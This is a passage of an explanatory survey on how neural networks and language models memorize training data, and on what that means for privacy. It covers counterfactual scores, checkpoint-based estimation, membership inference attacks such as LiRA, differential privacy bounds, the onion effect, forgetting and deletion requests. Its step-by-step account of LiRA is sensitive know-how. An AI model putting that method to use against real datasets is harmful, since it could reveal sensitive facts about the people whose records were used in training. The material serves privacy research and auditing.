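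The formula predicted the average output on new random subsets with a correlation above 0.99. It also identified fragile predictions. For about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images made networks misclassify them. But fitting the formulas required training 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. Although each took only 17 seconds to train, Zhang and colleagues considered the method infeasible for language models.

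### Scoring a single training run

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) argue in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* that averages over many training runs cannot show whether one released model has memorized a text, and that averaging hides the effect of when a model trains on the text. Their alternative uses checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, and requires no retraining.

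The method is difference-in-differences, which economists use to estimate the effect of a policy by comparing changes in an affected group with changes in an unaffected one. Here the affected group is the batch of texts that the model trains on at step g, and the comparison group is a set of held-out texts. Let Y(g, c) be the batch's average log-likelihood at checkpoint c, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each text, averaged over the batch. The estimated memorization is

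[Y(g, c) − Y(g, g − 1)] − [Y(held-out, c) − Y(held-out, g − 1)]

In an invented example, the average log-likelihood just before step 10,000 is −5,020 for the batch and −5,000 for the held-out texts. At step 20,000, the averages are −4,950 and −4,960. The batch improved by 70 and the held-out texts by 40, so the estimated effect of training on the batch is 30. Comparing the two groups only at step 20,000 would give 10, because the batch was harder to predict to begin with.

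The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without training on the batch, the model would have improved on it by as much, on average, as on the held-out texts. Random shuffling of the training data makes this plausible. The method also assumes that training on a batch has no effect before it happens, which is safe here.

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, whose checkpoints and training data are public. During the first pass through the data, larger models memorized more and kept more of what they memorized, while the smallest showed no lasting memorization. Memorization right after training on a text was strongest when the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was high. At the end of the pass, the most recent texts were the most memorized, and many earlier groups of texts no longer showed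 a detectable effect. The 12-billion-parameter model's pattern over time closely resembled that of the 410-million-parameter model.

This method addresses the objection about averaging over runs, but it doesn't give scores for single documents. Because checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, each group contained about a million sequences, and Lesci and colleagues evaluated 100 of them. A group's average can therefore be close to zero even if the model strongly memorized a few of its sequences.

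### Other baselines

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* that a document's memorization score can hide memorization, so researchers should look at the influence of every training example on the document. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 times on small sets of questions and answers. Each record had a 50% chance of being included in each run. Some records were unique, while others came in five versions: the original answer and four copies with one token changed.

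Records with near-duplicates had an average memorization score of 0.495, compared with 1.410 for unique records. (The scores can exceed 1 because they measure loss instead of accuracy.) Yet the models reproduced the answers in records with near-duplicates far more accurately, with an average BLEU score of 0.363 against 0.070 for unique records. BLEU measures overlap with the true text on a scale from 0 to 1. The distribution of influences distinguished the two groups. The largest influence was on average nine times the second largest for unique records, but only 1.3 times the second largest for records with near-duplicates, because the versions shared the influence. In CIFAR-10, a search for similarly small ratios found real near-duplicates.

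The text experiment used artificial near-duplicates, but the problem is general, because a model's ability to reproduce a text depends on all copies of that text together.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter baseline, which they call contextual memorization. As a model trains without a given text, its loss on that text typically falls while it learns the language, then rises as it overfits to other texts. The ordinary score compares IN and OUT models after the same amount of training. The contextual score uses the lowest loss that the OUT model reaches at any epoch:

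contextual memorization = (lowest OUT loss − current IN loss) / lowest OUT loss

Suppose the OUT loss falls to 2.0 at epoch 5 and climbs to 3.0 by epoch 60, when the IN loss is 1.0. The contextual score uses the lowest OUT loss, so it is (2.0 − 1.0)/2.0, or 0.50. The same ratio with the current OUT loss is (3.0 − 1.0)/3.0, or 0.67. Ghosh and colleagues proved that the contextual score is never higher than the ratio with the current loss. The models in the 2021 experiments overfitted for most of their 60 epochs, so part of the rise in scores during training probably came from OUT models getting worse.

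A drawback of the stricter baseline is that it may not match any single OUT model on all texts, because each text's lowest loss can occur at a different epoch. An exact calculation also requires retraining without each text. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this retraining by using similar held-out texts instead, but they validated the shortcut mainly on artificial languages in which they knew how often each string occurs.

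The cheapest alternative needs no retraining. Tests for reproduced text implicitly assume, as Lesci and colleagues point out, that a model could not have produced the text without training on it. This is reasonable for long, complex passages but not for short or predictable ones. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, add a check for common endings. They count an ending s as memorized after a beginning p only if

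P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

where P(s | p) is the probability that the model continues p with s, P(s) is the average probability of s after randomly chosen beginnings from the training data, and m and n are thresholds. "John Doe" may be a likely continuation of a sentence about a murder, but it is also fairly likely after other beginnings, so it fails the second condition.

On 50 pairs from Wikipedia text, the logarithm of this ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization. In the largest versions of two older model families, LLaMA and OPT, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that passed the first condition failed the second. These percentages depend on the choice of n, and the check can also count generalization as memorization. For example, a list of the numbers from 51 to 100 is very unlikely after a random beginning and very likely after the numbers from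 1 to 50, so it would count as memorized even though OUT models would also predict it.

### What small models can say about current ones

The 2021 scores are not estimates for current models. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) note in *Hubble* that controlled studies of this kind use models that differ substantially from commercial ones. Developers usually train large models on most of their data only once or a few times, which reduces dependence on single documents compared with training for 60 epochs. But the Pythia results indicate that larger models memorize more from the same exposure.

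A direct test suggests that one early exposure has little lasting effect. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained models with 124 million parameters in runs that were identical until step 200 of 9,536, when each model received one of several short passages in a batch of 256 texts. Fifty steps later, in all eight repetitions, models that had trained on a passage predicted it measurably better than models that had received a different one. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference. A small effect may have remained, and the exposure came when almost all of training was still ahead.

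Wei and colleagues studied larger models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They inserted passages, biographies and test questions into the training data between 0 and 256 times, choosing at random how often each text appeared. Because the choice was random, comparing inserted texts with those left out gives the average effect of training on them, without training hundreds of models. Texts that appeared the same number of times were memorized less in the larger dataset. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models change during training, concludes that verbatim memorization requires substantial repetition. It adds that when a model seems to have memorized a text after one exposure, it has often reconstructed a template.

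Larger models should follow the general pattern of the 2021 results, depending most on documents that they can learn but cannot predict from the rest of the data. The documents themselves will differ. For example, Arabic text was rare in an English news dataset, but it is much less unusual in the multilingual data behind many current models. Zhang and colleagues also suspected that more capable models would show strong influence between documents that share meaning but little wording, which they rarely found in their own models.

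For models too large to retrain, researchers can use new text in place of OUT models. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with similar passages written later. The model correctly completed the next ten tokens for 7.5% of the training passages and 1.8% of the new ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization reflected predictability. The comparison depends on the two groups being similar, but articles about later events may be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to memorization.

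## What does the score say about privacy?

The memorization score also measures how well a simple privacy attack works. In membership inference, an attacker who has a record and can query a trained model guesses whether the record was in the training data. The answer can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained the model only on cancer patients' records, membership reveals a diagnosis.

Suppose the attacker guesses "member" whenever the model labels the example correctly. The true-positive rate is the probability of this guess when the example was in the training data, which is the accuracy of IN models. The false-positive rate is the probability of the same guess when it was not, which is the accuracy of OUT models. Therefore

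true-positive rate − false-positive rate = IN accuracy − OUT accuracy = mem(A, S, i)

This difference is the attack's advantage over random guessing. If the example is equally likely to be a member or not, the attacker is right with probability (1 + mem)/2. At a score of 0.70, for example, the attacker is right 85% of the time.

A record with a high score is exposed even to an attacker who sees only the predicted label. Records with low scores may still be exposed to an attacker who also sees how confident the model is.

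### Attacks that use confidence

The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, compares the whole range of confidence in IN and OUT models:

1. Train many models on random halves of the available data, so that each example has equal numbers of IN and OUT models.
2. For a given example, take the probability p that each model assigns to the correct label and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)). Probabilities pile up near 0 or 1, but the converted values roughly follow a normal distribution.
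3. Fit one normal distribution to the IN models' values and another to the OUT models' values.
4. Compute the same value for the model under attack, and divide its density under the IN distribution by its density under the OUT distribution. A high ratio suggests membership.

In a hypothetical case, the IN values average 7 (a probability of 99.9%) and the OUT values average 4 (a probability of 98.2%), both with a standard deviation of 1. Nearly all models label the example correctly, so its memorization score is about 0. Yet an attacker who guesses "member" whenever the value exceeds 5.5 has a true-positive rate of 93% and a false-positive rate of 7%.

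Subset retraining with m = n/2 produces the models that LiRA requires. A version of LiRA that takes less compute uses only OUT models and checks whether the attacked model is unusually confident compared with them. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its true-positive rate was at most 20% lower than that of the full attack with the same number of models.

Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attacks by their true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses randomly about everyone else is barely better than chance on average, but it is a serious threat to the people it identifies. The table compares LiRA with an older attack that guesses "member" whenever an example's loss is below a fixed threshold, which is the same for all examples. The first figure is the true-positive rate at a false-positive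 rate of 0.1%, and the second is the share of correct guesses when half the examples are members.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | WikiText-103 (Wikipedia text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single loss threshold | 0.0% / 59.4% | 0.0% / 78.0% | 0.1% / 50.0% |
| LiRA | 8.4% / 63.8% | 27.6% / 82.6% | 1.4% / 65.6% |

The single threshold fails because most of the images with the lowest loss are ones that any model classifies easily. Among the 1% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss, only 48% were members. LiRA avoids this mistake by comparing each image with its own OUT models. It is still widely regarded as the strongest attack of its kind at very low false-positive rates, according to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026).

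Averages are also a poor guide to who is most at risk. The CIFAR-10 models reached 90% test accuracy and the ImageNet models 65%. Both fitted their training data perfectly, which implies average memorization scores of about 0.10 and 0.35. Yet the CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack at low false-positive rates. *TRAP* cites a 2026 audit of medical imaging models by Moritz Knolle and colleagues. The attack in that audit barely beat chance overall, but it could infer membership almost perfectly for some patients, disproportionately those from under-represented groups.

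### The limit set by differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what any such attack can achieve. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ by one example and any set R of possible outcomes,

P[A(S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S′) ∈ R] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. A common way to achieve this is to limit how much each example can change the model in a training step and then add random noise.

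The definition implies a limit on the memorization score. Let a be the probability that an IN model labels an example correctly and b the same probability for an OUT model. Applying the definition to correct labels, and then to wrong labels with the two datasets swapped, gives

a ≤ e^ε · b + δ
1 − b ≤ e^ε · (1 − a) + δ

Adding the two inequalities and writing m for the score a − b gives 1 + m ≤ e^ε(1 − m) + 2δ, and so

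m ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)

With δ = 0, the limit on the score is about 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.76 at ε = 2. At ε = 8 it is above 0.999, so the guarantee rules out almost no scores, although actual scores may be much lower. Feldman gives a simpler limit, e^ε − 1 + δ, which exceeds 1 when ε is above about 0.7. A stability result by Ravikumar and colleagues corresponds to a limit of 1 − e^(−ε), or 0.63 at ε = 1.

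The derivation also holds if a and b are the probabilities that an attacker guesses "member", whatever the guess is based on, so the same limit applies to LiRA's advantage. A low memorization score does not guarantee such a limit, because it concerns only the predicted label.

This protection reduces accuracy on rare examples. If a singleton in a ten-class problem has a label that can't be inferred from the rest of the data, OUT models get it right 10% of the time. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, IN models can get it right at most e × 10%, or about 27%, of the time. If the long-tail theory is right, IN models will do similarly badly on new examples from the same group.

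Feldman calculated that, with ten classes, setting ε = ln 6 (about 1.8) reduces accuracy as much as capping every memorization score at 0.5. The loss is proportional to 1 − e^ε/10, so it is about 1.8 times as large at ε = 1. In the example with 5,000 Zipf-distributed groups, the loss at ε = 1 is about 6.4 percentage points with 10,000 training examples and 2.7 points with 50,000. The loss also depends on how varied the data is. At ε = ln 6 with 50,000 examples, having 25,000 groups instead of 5,000 doubles the loss to about 3.1 points. A developer could use a weaker privacy setting for populations that lose more accuracy, but members of those populations would then face more privacy risk.

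Early results with private training fit this pattern. Feldman cites privately trained models from 2017 that reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a more varied dataset of house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% without private training.

### Removing exposed examples exposes others

An apparently easier alternative is to find and remove the most exposed examples. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, measured how often LiRA guessed each image's membership correctly, and removed the 5,000 most exposed images, which were mostly atypical or mislabeled. They then trained new models on random halves of the remaining images and repeated the attack.

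At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the true-positive rate was 1.5% on the full dataset and 0.1% on the 45,000 less exposed images alone. One would therefore expect a rate of 0.1% after removing the more exposed images, but the actual rate was 0.6%, because the removal made some of the remaining images more exposed. Removing the images in 50 rounds of 100, with new measurements each time, gave almost the same result.

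Carlini and colleagues ruled out four other explanations:

- **Noise.** If the measurements were unreliable, the first round might have missed many exposed images. But two separate sets of 100,000 models gave scores with a correlation of 0.9998 and agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images.
- **Dataset size.** Smaller datasets might increase the risk to every image. But removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 least exposed, left the attack's success nearly unchanged.
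- **Model capacity.** Removing memorized images might free up room to memorize others. In that case, 5,000 new outliers should fill the room and protect the remaining images. Adding randomly labeled CIFAR-100 images did not have this effect.
- **Duplicates.** The effect persisted after the removal of 5,275 duplicate images.

A better explanation is that similar images lower one another's memorization scores. If a dataset contains two photographs of herons in the same unusual pose, the model can learn the pose from either one. Removing one leaves the other as the only example of that pose and raises its score, even though the photograph itself has not changed.

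To test this, Carlini and colleagues picked ten images whose exposure had risen most after the removal, excluding images with duplicates. The attack's average advantage on these images had risen from 0.42 to 0.80. For each target, they used the existing models to find the 25 training images whose absence most helped the attack. Removing only those 25 raised the advantage by 0.22 on average, more than half of the 0.38 gained in the original removal. For ten random targets, removing 25 images chosen the same way raised it by only 0.08.

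This is good evidence that a few nearby outliers can hide an image, but the strongest result comes from targets selected because they showed a large effect. Exposure also rose for ten images that had seemed safe, with initial advantages below 0.02. Removing 25 chosen images raised their average advantage to 0.14.

Adding copies of a photograph does not protect privacy either. Two copies lower each other's memorization scores, but if both are always included in the training data or left out together, an attacker has to distinguish two copies from none, which is easier than distinguishing one from none.

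### Forgetting during training

Exposure also depends on when a model last trained on an example. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) studies this effect. It defines a training procedure as having forgotten an example if, k steps after the example was last used, a given attack succeeds at a rate of at most α. If guessing is right half the time, α = 50% means the attack does no better than chance. The definition covers only that attack, whereas differential privacy limits all attacks, even immediately after the model trains on the example.

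They inserted test examples into training and then continued on ordinary data. For speech and text, the examples were artificial secrets, and the measure was exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

A secret's rank is its position when all possible secrets are ordered from most to least likely under the model. If an attacker tries the secrets in that order, each additional point of exposure halves the number of guesses needed.

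| Model and data | Inserted examples | Result after the last use |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 on ImageNet | Images repeated 10 times in one batch at epoch 50 | Share of correct "member" guesses fell to about 65% over 10 epochs |
| Speech recognition on LibriSpeech | Secrets repeated 20 times, removed after 50,000 steps | Exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in 10,000 steps, then to about 2 after another 40,000 |
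| Language model with 110 million parameters on C4 | Random tokens, repeated 1 to 100 times in one batch | Exposure fell to the level of guessing within 10,000 steps |

The drop from 14.0 to 5.6 made the speech secrets about 330 times harder to guess. Models forgot repeated or difficult examples more slowly, so the examples most exposed at first also stayed exposed longest. They also forgot an example more slowly if the learning rate fell soon after they trained on it, because later updates were too small to overwrite its effect.

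Forgetting depends on randomness that the attacker does not know. Jagielski and colleagues considered an attacker who knows all the other training data and the exact order of the batches. This attacker can repeat the training run with and without the example and check which result matches the real model. The example changes the weights at one step, and deterministic training never makes the two runs identical again. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, this attack was still at least 97% accurate dozens of epochs later. The accuracy of an attacker without that knowledge fell steadily.

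If the attacker doesn't know which random examples came after the target, many final models are possible with or without it, and the two sets of possible models overlap more as training continues. For a simple model that estimates an average, Jagielski and colleagues proved that a measure of the difference between the two sets shrinks at least in proportion to 1/k. They also constructed a case where randomness is not enough, because one outlier permanently changes how a clustering algorithm groups the data.

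The memorization score averages over the random choices made in training, so it is a poor measure of the privacy risk from an attacker who knows those choices. Against an attacker who doesn't, forgetting can protect examples used early in a long training run, but it offers little protection to those used just before release.

### Deletion requests and privacy audits

Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR give people a right to have their data deleted, which raises the question of what to do with a model already trained on it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) argues that research on "unlearning" mixes two goals. A personal deletion request calls for untraining, which removes the effect of specific examples so that the model is indistinguishable from one trained without them. Removing knowledge of how to build weapons calls for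 unlearning, which removes a whole concept or behavior, including what the model learned about it from examples that nobody listed.

After successful untraining, a model may still label the deleted example correctly, because a model that never trained on it might do so too. For an example with a very low memorization score, Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that leaving the model unchanged is close enough to untraining. That isn't enough for privacy, because LiRA may still detect that an example was in the training data even when models predict its label correctly with or without training on it. Examples with low individual scores can also have a large effect as a group. For instance, ten near-identical photographs of one person can each score close to 0, even though deleting all ten changes the model's predictions considerably.

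Differential privacy is a safer basis than the memorization score for leaving a model unchanged after a deletion request. If training was (ε, δ)-differentially private, the model already meets the corresponding standard for deleting any one record. For k records and δ = 0, the guarantee weakens to kε, so deleting ten records from a model trained with ε = 0.1 gives the same guarantee as deleting one from a model trained with ε = 1.

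Membership inference is a reasonable test of untraining but not of unlearning, because an attack may fail to detect the listed examples even though the model still has the unwanted knowledge from other examples. Even for untraining, a failed attack is not conclusive, because a stronger one might succeed.

Because of the onion effect, honoring one person's deletion request can expose someone else. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could request the deletion of chosen records to expose a particular person. An audit based on attacks therefore applies only to the dataset the model was trained on, and developers need to repeat it after deletions. The limit from differential privacy applies to every dataset, so it still holds after deletions if the new model is trained with the same guarantee.

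Audits that rely on easily computed proxies need particular caution. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) note in *SoK*, a survey of memorization research, that examples with large gradients are often, but not always, easier to attack. They describe memorization, privacy loss and vulnerability to attack as closely connected but not causally linked.

The pair of models in *TRAP* can be used to estimate the score with less compute, though this still requires retraining. The target model is trained on a random half of the data and the reference model on the other half. For a text in the target's half, the target is a typical model trained on a random half that includes the text, and the reference is a typical one trained on a random half without it. The expected difference in their log-likelihoods for the text is therefore exactly the memorization score at a subset size of one half.

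The estimate from a single pair can be very noisy. For example, if a text's log-likelihood per token varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimate from one pair would have a standard deviation of about 0.28. Averaging 100 independent pairs would reduce that to about 0.03. One pair can therefore show that a group of records is exposed, but it is weak evidence about any one person.

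The comparison can also guide training. *TRAP* adds a penalty whenever the target assigns a token a much higher probability than the reference does. In one test, 20 of 2,000 fictional job-applicant records contained a random number that the model could predict only by memorizing it. Stopping training when performance on held-out data peaked did not protect these numbers, because the model memorized them while the other 1,980 records were still improving that performance. The penalty reduced memorization almost to the level of an untrained model, with very little loss of performance. Differential privacy came close to that level only with a much larger loss. Unlike differential privacy, the penalty provides no formal guarantee, and the experiments did not include an attacker who trains comparison models, as LiRA does.
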